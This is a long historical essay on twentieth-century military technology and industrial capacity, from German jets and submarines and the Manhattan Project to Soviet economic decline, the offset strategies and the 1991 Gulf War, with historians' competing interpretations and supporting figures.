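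Historians disagree about why the jet came so late. Neufeld stresses its engines, which needed an overhaul every few flying hours. Sharp (2022), in *10 myths you shouldn't believe about the Messerschmitt 262*, replies that engines were ready before the airframes until about December 1944. The engines lasted only 25 to 30 hours in total, but pilots wrecked most of the aircraft before then.

Sharp puts much of the blame on the manufacturer. In May 1943 the air ministry decided to replace Messerschmitt's older fighter, the Bf 109, with the Me 262. The company had built a large and profitable supply chain around the Bf 109, and Willy Messerschmitt persuaded Hitler to reverse the decision. A year later Hitler ordered that the jet serve only as a bomber, though nobody had designed bomb racks for it, and he did not relent until November 1944. If Sharp is right, Germany's success in mass-producing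 the Bf 109 hindered production of a better fighter.

The German navy had a stronger reason to change designs. Its older submarines travelled on the surface and dived to attack or hide, and by 1943 Allied aircraft with radar were finding them there. Germany lost 41 submarines in May 1943. Building more of the same type would have meant losing more crews.

The Type XXI submarine could stay underwater almost all the time. *Getting ready*, on uboat.net, gives its top underwater speed as 17 knots, more than twice that of older boats. It could cruise silently at 5 knots for 365 miles, while an older submarine managed 100 miles at 2 knots. It used a snorkel for about three hours a day to charge its batteries, so aircraft seldom had much chance of spotting it.

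The navy planned to have 381 Type XXIs by 1 May 1945:

| | Submarines |
|---|---|
| Not built because of poor organisation | 202 |
| Not built because of bombing | 60 |
| Lost in trials, training or transit | 20 |
| Still fitting out, on trials or in training | 86 |
| Almost ready for combat | 12 |
| Fully ready for combat | 1 |

To save time, 32 factories made the hull sections, though most had little or no experience with submarines. Prefabrication had worked for American cargo ships, but those were simple vessels of a proven design. Type XXI sections often did not fit together. Weapons and Warfare reports that American officers who examined a captured boat in 1946 thought its hull was too weak for deep water. Crews also needed six or seven months of training, twice the usual time, and British mines closed the main training area.

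U-2511, the one submarine that was fully ready, found a British cruiser off Scotland on 4 May 1945. Its captain had just heard of the surrender, so he made a mock attack and left unseen. The National Interest's *The Strange Tale of Nazi Germany's Super Submarines* reports that neither U-2511 nor U-3008, the other Type XXI to meet enemy ships at sea, fired a torpedo in combat.

Jones (2014), in *Innovation for Its Own Sake*, considers the Type XXI a more rational choice than its reputation as a "wonder weapon" suggests. The losses of 1943 support him, since the navy's existing fleet was no longer useful, whatever its size. His argument is weaker for the production plan, which committed Germany to hundreds of boats before anyone had tested one at sea.

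### Why the atomic bomb needed huge factories

Scientists outside the United States also understood the science behind the atomic bomb. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in designing a bomb, but it could not spare the labour and materials for the necessary plants, and any plant in Britain would have been within range of German bombers. Its scientists joined the American effort, the Manhattan Project.

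The difficulty was getting the material. About 1 in 139 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by a weight difference of little more than 1 per cent.

One method was to turn uranium into a gas and pump it through barriers with microscopic holes. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. In this gas, molecules with the two kinds of uranium weigh 349 and 352 units, and their speeds differ by the square root of that ratio:

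√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

Each stage can therefore raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 per cent. To get from 1:138 to 9:1, or 90 per cent purity, the ratio has to rise about 1,240 times. The number of stages, n, must satisfy

1.0043ⁿ ≈ 1,240

This gives about 1,660 stages even with perfect barriers. The plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had nearly 3,000, yet in 1945 it enriched the uranium only partway.

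A second Oak Ridge plant completed the enrichment with magnets. Uranium atoms in a vacuum follow curved paths through a magnetic field, and the lighter ones curve more sharply into a separate collector. Each machine collected tiny amounts, so the project built more than 1,100. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed over 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, most of what the plants had produced.

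The other route to a bomb used plutonium, which forms within days when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a reactor. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium, so this route did not require separating uranium isotopes. But a tonne of uranium yielded only a few hundred grams of plutonium, and the material was so radioactive that workers had to process it by remote control behind thick concrete. The first experimental reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, produced at most 200 watts. Less than two years later, the first of three large reactors at Hanford in Washington State started up, with a design output of 250 million watts.

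At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people, most of them in construction. More than 90 per cent of its cost went on building plants and producing fissile material, while the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs took about 3 per cent. Nobody knew in 1942 which production method would work, so the United States built plants for several at once, whereas a country with fewer resources would have had to pick one.

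The atomic bomb project cost two billion dollars, less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. In 1944, American factories produced that value of combat munitions every two and a half weeks. The B-29, the bomber that carried the atomic bombs, cost about three billion dollars to develop and build.

The V-2 was probably about as heavy a burden on the German economy as the atomic bomb was on the American one. At the official exchange rate, its cost of two billion marks came to $800 million, and the American economy was more than three times as large as the German one. The official rate overvalued the mark, so the true burden was somewhat lower. Germany could not simply have spent the money on a bomb instead. Neufeld doubts that it could have built the separation plants under Allied bombing, even if its physicists had produced a working reactor and a design.

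The result was four bombs, by Harrison's count. The United States tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and one on Nagasaki on 9 August, and did not use the fourth. The two attacks killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29s with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. The atomic bomb let one aircraft do the damage of a large raid, but the only country that had the bomb in 1945 could already mount such raids. About 300 B-29s had burned much of Tokyo in March.

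### What made Japan surrender

By the summer of 1945, Japan had lost most of its navy and merchant shipping, and fire raids had burned large parts of more than 60 cities. Its leaders still hoped to inflict enough losses on an invasion force to make the United States offer better terms. They also hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, would mediate.

The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria, in Japanese-occupied China, a few hours later. On the morning of 9 August Japan's six most senior leaders met in Tokyo, and news of the bombing of Nagasaki arrived while they were talking. They split three to three over how many conditions to attach to a surrender. Emperor Hirohito sided that night with the three whose only condition was that the throne be preserved. After the leaders argued further over the American reply, he accepted the Allied terms on 14 August.

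Sadao Asada, in *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998), argues that the bomb mattered most. His best evidence is that Hirohito told the foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war must end. The bomb also let the army give in without admitting that it had been outfought, because it could blame enemy science.

Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), puts more weight on the Soviet declaration of war. The six leaders did not meet as a group for three days after Hiroshima, but they met within hours of the Soviet attack. It ended any hope of Soviet mediation and threatened a Soviet occupation of northern Japan. Hirohito's broadcast to the nation mentioned a "cruel" new bomb, but his message to the armed forces two days later cited the Soviet entry into the war and did not mention the bomb.

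The Bombing Survey took a third position, concluding that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the bomb, the Soviet attack or an invasion. The historian Barton Bernstein later showed that the Survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders gave this conclusion little support. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993), argues more carefully that military weakness led Japan to surrender. In his account, the blockade had starved the army of fuel and equipment, and the rapid Soviet advance in Manchuria convinced its leaders that they could not hold the home islands either.

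The blockade explains why Japan could no longer win, but it had been tightening for more than a year, so it does not explain why Japan surrendered in the second week of August. The timing suggests that the bomb and the Soviet attack prompted the surrender. They came so close together that the evidence cannot clearly separate their effects, and Hirohito's remark of 8 August shows only that he wanted peace, as he already had in June. The bomb and the Soviet attack probably both hastened a surrender that American ships, submarines and bombers had already made likely.

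### Fifty bombs and thirty bombers

For the next four years only the United States had atomic bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) gave the first official figures for how many it had. The first four numbers are for the end of 1945 and the middle of 1946, 1947 and 1948, and the last is a later estimate for the end of 1949.

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
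|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bombs | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | about 170 |

Bomb production was slow at first. Many scientists had gone back to their universities, and the graphite in the Hanford reactors was swelling, so managers shut the oldest one down in 1946 to preserve it. Tests in the spring of 1948 showed how to get more bombs out of the same material, and the stockpile then grew quickly.

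None of the bombs was ready to use. According to Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and ground crews had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over the top and hoist it into the bomb bay. In 1948 only about 30 B-29s could carry the bomb, all in a single group in New Mexico. A civilian agency held the bombs, and President Harry Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces.

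The crews were not ready either. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered all of them to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. None completed the mission as planned.

An American war plan of the time called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, far more bombs than the United States had in mid-1948. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning western Europe. The Soviet Union had fought on after economic losses on a similar scale in 1941 and 1942.

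The monopoly gave the United States only limited influence over what the Soviet government did. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support. In June, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. The western powers broke the blockade with a large fleet of ordinary transport aircraft, which was more useful in this crisis than the bomb. Over the following year, the aircraft flew in more than two million tons of food, coal and other supplies.

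The bomb may still have had an effect, since Stalin did not order his forces to shoot down the transports. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. It is hard to prove that the monopoly made him more careful, because he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one, and the United States had shown no sign of wanting to start one.

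### How the monopoly ended

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. It tested one on 29 August 1949, about four years after starting a full-scale programme. Three weeks later the Central Intelligence Agency, which had not yet learned of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

Spies saved the Soviet programme time. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but the government made them copy the American one first because it knew the American design worked. They tested their own design in 1951. Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, so Fuchs and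 others probably shortened the American monopoly by two or three years.

The Soviet Union could not use the drawings without plutonium, and to make plutonium it had to build its own version of Hanford. It began with hardly any uranium. Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and the government then opened mines across eastern Europe and Central Asia. Prisoners did much of the construction of a secret reactor complex in the Urals, which started up in June 1948. An American intelligence estimate of 1950, which Holloway cites, put the programme's workforce at 330,000 to 460,000, most of them miners. That is about three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, although the Manhattan Project figure leaves out most of the miners who supplied the project.

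Groves had expected backward Soviet industry to delay the Soviet bomb programme for much longer. As with tanks in 1942, the Soviet government could concentrate labour and materials on one task, whatever the harm to the rest of the economy. American success had also removed the biggest risk, since Soviet planners knew from August 1945 that a bomb was possible and soon learned which methods had worked.

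The Soviet air force got a bomber in much the same way. Three damaged or fuel-starved B-29s had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Soviet engineers took one apart and copied it. The copies could reach Britain but could not fly to most American cities and back. The United States kept a large lead in the number of nuclear weapons until the 1970s, but from 1949 it could no longer count on being the only country to use them.

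## Soviet heavy industry and American technology in the Cold War

After building its first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union invested heavily in industry and arms for decades. By 1980 it made nearly 50 percent more steel than the United States and had more than four times as many tanks. It had also overtaken the United States in nuclear warheads. Yet it gave up control of eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in 1991, without having fought the war for which it had built most of these weapons.

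| About 1980 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Steel output (million tonnes a year) | 148 | 101 |
| Tanks in service | about 50,000 | about 11,000 |
| Nuclear warheads | about 30,000 | about 24,000 |

Soviet factories also turned out far more metal-cutting machine tools than American ones did.

### Indices that put the Soviet Union first

Indices of national power that add up such totals favoured the Soviet Union. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) put it ahead of the United States from the early 1970s until the late 1980s.

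Ray Cline went further. He had been the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in the 1960s and had run the State Department's intelligence bureau until 1973. In 1977, after leaving government, he published an index that rated the Soviet Union about twice as powerful as the United States. His formula was

perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

In the formula, C stands for "critical mass" (population and territory), E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for national will. *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power* (Höhn, 2011) lists the weights. In the 1977 version, a country could get up to 105 points for critical mass, 200 for its economy and 210 for its armed forces. Gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) accounted for at most 100 of these 515 points, and the formula did not directly measure output per worker.

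Cline set the scores for purpose and will by his own judgement. Each could be as high as 1, so together they could double a country's physical score or shrink it to almost nothing. Suppose one country has 500 physical points and another has 450. If Cline gave the first a multiplier of 0.7 and the second 1.4, their final scores would be 350 and 630, and the physically weaker country would look 1.8 times as strong. The United States had recently lost the Vietnam War, which probably made its will look poor.

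Cline thought that governments act on how powerful a rival seems, and he said openly that he meant to measure that. His index may therefore be better evidence of how powerful countries seemed in Washington than of who would have won a war. Höhn notes that after the Cold War Cline halved the weight of military strength and moved the points for energy, minerals, industry and food to trade.

The shortcut for net resources, GDP times GDP per person, gives the opposite ranking, with the United States well ahead. The CIA estimated Soviet GNP in 1983 at 55 per cent of the American figure. The Soviet Union had about 272 million people and the United States 234 million, so Soviet output per head was about 47 per cent of the American level. Soviet net resources were therefore about a quarter of America's. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that the Soviet economy peaked at about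 45 per cent of the size of the American one, around 1975. On his figure, Soviet net resources at the peak were about a sixth of America's.

### Twice the inputs for half the output

*A Comparison of Soviet and US Industrial Performance* (Kouwenhoven, 1997) used unpublished Soviet factory records, which became available to researchers after the Soviet Union broke up, to compare value added in the two countries. Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials, energy and other goods it buys. In 1987, value added in Soviet manufacturing was 42.5 per cent of the American level in total and 24.8 per cent per worker, so Soviet manufacturing employed about 1.7 times as many people. The Soviet economy as a whole used roughly twice the inputs of the American economy to produce about half the output.

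Wasted materials account for part of the gap. Soviet output per worker was 35 per cent of the American level before Kouwenhoven subtracted bought-in goods, so Soviet factories must have used more materials and energy for each product than American ones. *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988), Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary of a study for the US Congress, reports that factories making heavy diesel engines scrapped about 1,200 pounds of every ton of steel. It also reports that the economy as a whole used two to three times as much energy per unit of output as other industrial countries.

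Soviet totals for steel and machine tools are less impressive than they look. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, reports that steel shortages held back the 1971–75 five-year plan even as Soviet steel output was overtaking America's. According to the congressional study, more than a quarter of Soviet metal-cutting machine tools were used to repair other equipment.

Kouwenhoven also found that, for most of the six decades after 1928, an hour of work in Soviet industry added less than 30 per cent as much value as an hour in American industry. The ratio reached its post-war peak of 29.7 per cent in 1980 and was 26.9 per cent in 1989. Rapid growth had made Soviet industry much larger, but compared with America's it was about as inefficient when the Cold War ended as when it outproduced Germany in tanks.

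Estimates of Soviet military spending in the 1980s vary, but many put it at 15 to 20 per cent of GDP, and some are higher. Harrison once published a document that implied 24 per cent, but he later decided it was probably a forgery. The United States spent about 6 per cent of its GDP. Because the Soviet economy was 55 per cent as large as the American one, the Soviet Union had to spend about 11 per cent of its GDP just to match American spending.

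A CIA revision in 1976 shows how inefficiency raised the burden of Soviet defence. The agency increased its estimate of defence's share of Soviet GNP from less than 8 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent. Noren explains that about 90 per cent of the increase in estimated spending came from better information about Soviet prices and costs, which showed that the army the CIA already knew about cost the Soviet economy far more than it had thought.

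### Why adding inputs stopped working

In the 1950s the Soviet economy grew so fast that Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, warned that the gap between it and the American economy would be dangerously narrow by 1970. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to overtake the United States in output per head by about the same date. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests were partly to blame, and growth partly recovered. It slowed again in the 1970s and fell to about 2 per cent a year between 1975 and 1985.

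The CIA at first blamed rising military spending for the slowdown in Soviet growth, but its analysts had dropped this explanation by 1970, according to *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018). Their figures at the time showed that defence took about 13 per cent of GNP in the mid-1950s, when growth was fast, and about 9 per cent in the 1960s, when it was slower. Later estimates are higher for both periods but show the same fall.

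They found a better explanation in productivity. Economists divide growth into the part that comes from more labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and the part that comes from using them better. With weights that Noren uses to illustrate the CIA's method,

output growth = 0.75 × labour growth + 0.25 × capital growth + productivity growth

If the workforce grew by 1 per cent a year and productivity did not grow, the government would have to increase the capital stock by 21 per cent a year to get output growth of 6 per cent. It could try to do this by investing a larger share of national income each year, but it would soon have little left for consumers or the army.

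If it instead invests a constant share, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output. Call that rate g. Then

g = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × g

which gives g = 1. However high the share of investment, the economy ends up growing no faster than its workforce. Productivity growth of 2 per cent a year would raise the long-run rate to about 3.7 per cent.

Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist and the leading Western expert on the Soviet economy, used reasoning of this kind in the 1960s. In 1961 he had been fairly optimistic about Soviet growth because the government could set the level of investment, but he came to see that this power was not enough. Investment rose from about 23 per cent of GNP in the late 1950s to 27 per cent in 1969, while growth slowed.

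A 1967 CIA study found that Soviet productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 per cent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 per cent in the early 1960s. That drop was large enough to explain the whole fall in output growth, from about 6.5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer later estimated that productivity grew only 0.1 per cent a year in the 1970s and shrank 0.2 per cent a year from 1980 to 1987.

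### Output targets and the trouble with copying

Output targets had suited the war, when the government mostly wanted more of a few known weapons and could count them. By the 1970s the economy made a vast range of products, many of which needed parts from hundreds of other plants, and planners could not judge quality or usefulness by counting units.

Output targets also discouraged managers from modernising. A manager who stopped a production line to install new machines might miss the year's target, so many kept old equipment until it wore out. They stored new machines or kept the old ones as backups. At one typical hydraulic equipment plant, two-thirds of the machinery was at least 16 years old. Repairs took 15 per cent of all industrial investment, five times the Western proportion. Long production runs had cut the cost of tanks in wartime, but they now kept outdated machinery and products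 in use.

Firms in market economies had a stronger reason to innovate than Soviet factories, which seldom risked losing customers to a competitor with a better product. The main exception was the arms industry, where military customers supervised development closely and the state provided the best staff and materials. This helps explain how an inefficient economy could launch the first satellite in 1957 and make good fighters and missiles.

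Copying had been less expensive than inventing, and it had worked for the B-29 bomber, but computers were much harder to copy. According to the congressional study, Soviet engineers needed longer to copy an IBM computer than IBM had needed to design it. A copy would therefore be out of date by the time it was ready, and even a perfect one would not give the factory's engineers the knowledge to design the next model.

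Technical knowledge crosses borders through publications, products and people. Joseph Berliner, an American specialist on Soviet industry, argued in 1973 that people carried it best and publications worst, but that the Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people. It allowed few of its engineers to work abroad and few foreigners to work in its factories.

In 1985 the Soviet Union made about 9,000 computers, while American firms sold about 7 million. Most of the American machines were small personal computers, so the ratio overstates the difference in computing power. But these small computers were spreading through American offices, laboratories and workshops, where engineers could use them to design other things. According to the congressional study, the United States led by seven to twelve years in computers, software and computer-controlled machine tools. By the 1980s the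 Soviet Union lagged in 15 of the 20 technologies that American officials considered most important for weapons.

### What Western economists and Soviet leaders knew

Trachtenberg shows that Western experts saw the Soviet economy's weakness well before the Soviet Union collapsed, contrary to what critics later claimed. Economists inside and outside the CIA were writing about the slowdown by the mid-1960s, when Soviet growth still looked respectable by Western standards. In 1977, the year of Cline's index, the CIA published a report that called a marked fall in growth in the 1980s "almost inevitable". After the collapse, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that the agency had described the Soviet economy as soaring, and also that it had overstated the economy's size by a factor of three.

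The charge that the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy is greatly exaggerated. The CIA put it at 58 per cent of the American economy in 1975, while Maddison's later figure was 45 per cent, so the agency's estimate was probably too high by a little under a third. Trachtenberg also doubts that a country as poor as Moynihan implied could have built such large armed forces.

The CIA made a worse mistake about weapons. Soviet purchases of new arms stopped growing in the mid-1970s, but until 1983 the agency kept reporting that total military spending was rising by 4 to 5 per cent a year. Noren writes that when the agency's analysts corrected this, senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted, because President Ronald Reagan was expanding American forces.

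Soviet leaders knew about the economic problem too. In 1965 Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin told the country that productivity was growing more slowly and that factories needed more freedom. Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, trusted the CIA's figures more than official Soviet ones. But the leaders feared that markets would weaken the party's control. The Berkeley economist Gregory Grossman had warned in the early 1960s that a mixture of commands and markets might be unstable, so even a limited reform could lead much further than the leaders wanted.

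Western economists explained the Soviet decline well but did not predict how it would end. Although some thought sudden change was possible, none could say whether the leadership would reform the system, let it stagnate or lose control of it.

### Nuclear weapons as the first offset

American planners in the early 1950s believed they could not match the Soviet army in Europe man for man. In 1952 NATO's members agreed to raise about 96 divisions, but they soon decided this would cost too much. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, turned to an offset strategy, which used better technology to make up for larger Soviet forces. He threatened to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons.

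The offset at first relied on bombers that could destroy Soviet cities and bases. The United States then added nuclear shells, short-range missiles and mines for use against armies on the battlefield, and stored thousands of them in Europe. One such weapon could destroy a concentration of tanks, so massing troops for an attack became dangerous. The US Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960, while the nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads to more than 18,000. The offset therefore depended on mass production as well as a technological lead.

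The strategy became much less credible once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. An American president who used nuclear weapons to save West Germany would risk losing New York, and allies could reasonably wonder whether he would do it. By the early 1970s the two countries had rough nuclear parity.

The United States considered defending itself with anti-missile weapons, fighters and shelters. In American calculations from the 1960s, which Noren describes, for each extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on missiles, the United States would have to spend three dollars to protect 70 per cent of its industry, two to protect 60 per cent, or one to protect 40 per cent. On those terms, the Soviet Union could defeat the defence with missiles that were not as good as American ones.

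### Precision weapons, sensors and stealth

Nuclear parity made the Soviet lead in tanks and troops worrying again. The next offset took shape in the 1970s under Harold Brown, the US secretary of defense from 1977 to 1981, and William Perry, a mathematician who ran the Pentagon's weapons research. They wanted non-nuclear weapons that could fill some of the roles of nuclear ones.

The argument started from accuracy. Suppose a bomb must land within 10 metres of a tank or bridge to destroy it. If half of all bombs fall within a distance m of the target, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance that at least one of n bombs lands close enough is

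1 − 0.5^(n × (10 ÷ m)²)

Cutting the typical miss from 100 metres to 10 reduces the number of bombs needed for a 50 per cent chance of hitting the target from 100 to one, provided that someone knows where the target is.

Finding the target was the harder part, so American planners paired precision weapons with new sensors. Soviet forces planned to attack in echelons, or waves. The first would fight NATO at the front, and fresh divisions behind it would then break through. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency began a project called Assault Breaker to hit these later waves while they were still on the road:

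1. An aircraft well behind NATO's lines would use radar to pick out columns of vehicles deep in enemy territory.
2. A ground station would combine the radar data with other intelligence and choose targets.
3. A missile would fly towards a column, with corrections on the way.
4. Above the column it would release small bombs, each of which would look for a vehicle and steer towards it.

In a 1982 test, five of these small bombs hit five tanks, but the tanks were standing still and nobody was shooting back. The United States never fielded the complete system, though it later built a radar aircraft and a missile developed from the project.

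Attacks on the later waves would have delayed them as well as destroying tanks. In the replacement equations, delay reduces the rate at which enemy units arrive. It also helps the smaller force fight the larger one in pieces, which improves its chances under the square law.

The United States built stealth aircraft to get past the Soviet Union's dense air defences. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so designers must make an aircraft's echo 10,000 times smaller to cut the range at which radar can detect it to a tenth, for example from 200 kilometres to 20. Part of the theory came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who published equations in 1962 for how radar waves scatter from edges. Engineers at the American firm Lockheed put his equations into a computer program and designed an aircraft of flat panels that reflected most radar waves away from the receiver. The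 F-117 stealth attack aircraft first flew in 1981.

### Ogarkov's warning

Soviet officers took these projects seriously. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Soviet theorists in the 1980s wrote of a "Military-Technical Revolution" in which American sensors and precision weapons would undercut Soviet advantages in troop numbers and in attacking in successive waves. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term assessments, borrowed the idea. He stressed that armed forces had to change how they organised and fought as well as acquire new machines.

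Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, was the best-known of the Soviet officers. In May 1984 he told the army's newspaper that new non-nuclear weapons could be at least ten times as destructive as existing ones, which would bring their effects close to those of nuclear weapons. He wanted more investment in advanced electronics, and in September he lost his post.

According to the American journalist Leslie Gelb, Ogarkov told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not match American weapons for a generation or two. Ogarkov said that modern arms depended on computers, and that American children played with them while his own ministry did not have one in every office. He thought catching up would take an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political one. Gelb published this account only after the Soviet Union had collapsed,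 so it is weaker evidence than the 1984 interview.

Many officers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the armed forces accepted the economic reforms of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, because they expected a modern civilian industry to give them better weapons later. In the meantime, the military had to give up money, managers and factories to civilian production.

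These fears show that the American lead worried the people it was meant to deter, but not that the weapons would have stopped an invasion. Much of the equipment was still in development, and Soviet officers who wanted larger budgets had reason to stress the threat. American forces first used precision weapons and stealth together on a large scale against Iraq in 1991, after the Cold War in Europe had ended.

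### Did technology win the Cold War?

According to one popular account, the United States won the arms race by forcing the Soviet Union to spend more than it could afford. In an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the historian Sarah Paine cites a similar claim that Gorbachev made to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, a year after he took office. He said the Americans were using the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defence, to exhaust the Soviet Union.

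The timing of Soviet spending fits this account poorly. Weapons purchases had levelled off by 1976 and stayed flat into the 1980s. The levelling off came before the new American weapons existed and well before Reagan's programme. Economic growth had been slowing since about 1960. The arms race took resources that a struggling economy badly needed, but Easterly and Fischer found that higher military spending contributed little to the slowdown of the 1980s.

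The United States also had richer allies. The Soviet Union had more industrial mass than the United States in several respects, but the Western alliance as a whole had the larger industrial base. The CIA calculated that America and its allies produced about three times as much as the Soviet Union and its allies in 1960, 1970 and 1980. The Western allies even led in steel, with the United States, Japan and the European Community making about 340 million tonnes in 1980, compared with about 210 million in the Soviet bloc.

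Soviet industrial mass achieved one of its main purposes. Nuclear parity made a direct attack on the Soviet Union almost unthinkable, whatever the quality of American aircraft. It may also have made it easier to withdraw from eastern Europe, because a country with tens of thousands of warheads did not need the region as a buffer against invasion.

The most developed argument for economic causes comes from Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They argue that decline made the old foreign policy too expensive and so pushed Soviet leaders towards retreat. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew by about 1 percentage point a year more than the Soviet one, on figures that probably flatter the Soviet side. They compare this with Britain between 1893 and 1913, when German growth exceeded British growth by 0.8 points a year.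 Britain responded by reducing its commitments and improving relations with rivals. (The total growth they give for each country implies a gap nearer to 1 point.)

Soviet growth figures also understated the decline. Many Soviet goods wore out quickly or were useless from the start, so 3 per cent growth in the Soviet Union was worth less than 3 per cent in America. Brooks and Wohlforth also stress that Western companies increasingly developed and made products across several countries. The Soviet Union was largely closed to foreign firms and could not easily join in.

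The Cold War historian Mark Kramer replied in 1999 to earlier versions of this argument. Records of Politburo meetings from 1980 onwards are full of worry about falling Soviet power, yet he argued that none of Gorbachev's predecessors would have considered what Gorbachev did. He reasoned that ideas must have mattered a great deal if the same decline produced such different policies. Wohlforth answered in *Ideology and the Cold War* that setting ideology against power was too crude, and he and Brooks later argued that Soviet policy had begun to change before 1985.

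Much of the dispute concerns Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening Communist rule in 1981. On 10 December, Andropov told the Politburo that Soviet troops would not go in, even if Solidarity took control. One of his reasons was that Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg (2014) accepts this reason as sincere in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* and concludes that economic weakness was restraining Soviet policy well before Gorbachev. Kramer considered the remark an anomaly. Three days later, the Polish government imposed martial law and crushed Solidarity itself, so the Soviet leaders never had to decide whether to let a Communist government fall.

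In 1989 Gorbachev let several eastern European governments fall rather than use force to keep them in office. Economic decline gave him strong reasons to cut the cost of the Soviet position in the region, but it did not dictate how far he would go. He could have kept more troops there and accepted slower growth for some years, as his predecessors had. He also loosened political control before he had a working economic reform. China's leaders, who faced a poorer and less advanced economy in the late 1970s, brought in markets while keeping a firm hold on political power.

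## The Gulf War of 1991 as a test of better weapons

Iraq had a large army with mostly Soviet-designed equipment, though it was not a great power. The United States and its allies fought that army in 1991 with many of the weapons and much of the training that the offset strategy had produced for a war in Europe.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition spent nearly six months assembling its forces, mainly in Saudi Arabia, and then bombed the Iraqi army for 38 days. It attacked on the ground on 24 February 1991 and stopped four days later. American marines drove straight into Kuwait, while two corps went round the western end of the Iraqi line. The main one, VII Corps, then turned east towards the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops.

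### Forces and losses

American planners had expected heavy casualties. According to the Dupuy Institute, military medical staff reportedly told the defense secretary in December 1990 to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. About 240 coalition troops died, 148 of them American.

Most of the figures below come from *Victory Misunderstood*, by the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996). His figures for Iraqi losses to bombing come from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned.

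| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | about 795,000 | 183,000 to 547,000 |
| Tanks lost | 15 | about 1,850 to air attack, up to 1,350 to VII Corps |
| Other armoured vehicles lost | about 25 | about 900 to air attack, up to 1,224 to VII Corps |
| Deaths | about 240 | unknown |

The Iraqi figures are uncertain because the Survey had no access to Iraqi records. It estimated that 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqi troops were in the theatre when the ground attack began, while the American command's wartime figure was 547,000. Under the square law, if the two armies had been equally good, the coalition would have been about twice as strong as Iraq using the highest estimate of Iraqi troops, and 19 times as strong using the lowest. Nobody has a reliable count of Iraqi deaths, and published estimates run from a few thousand to about 100,000.

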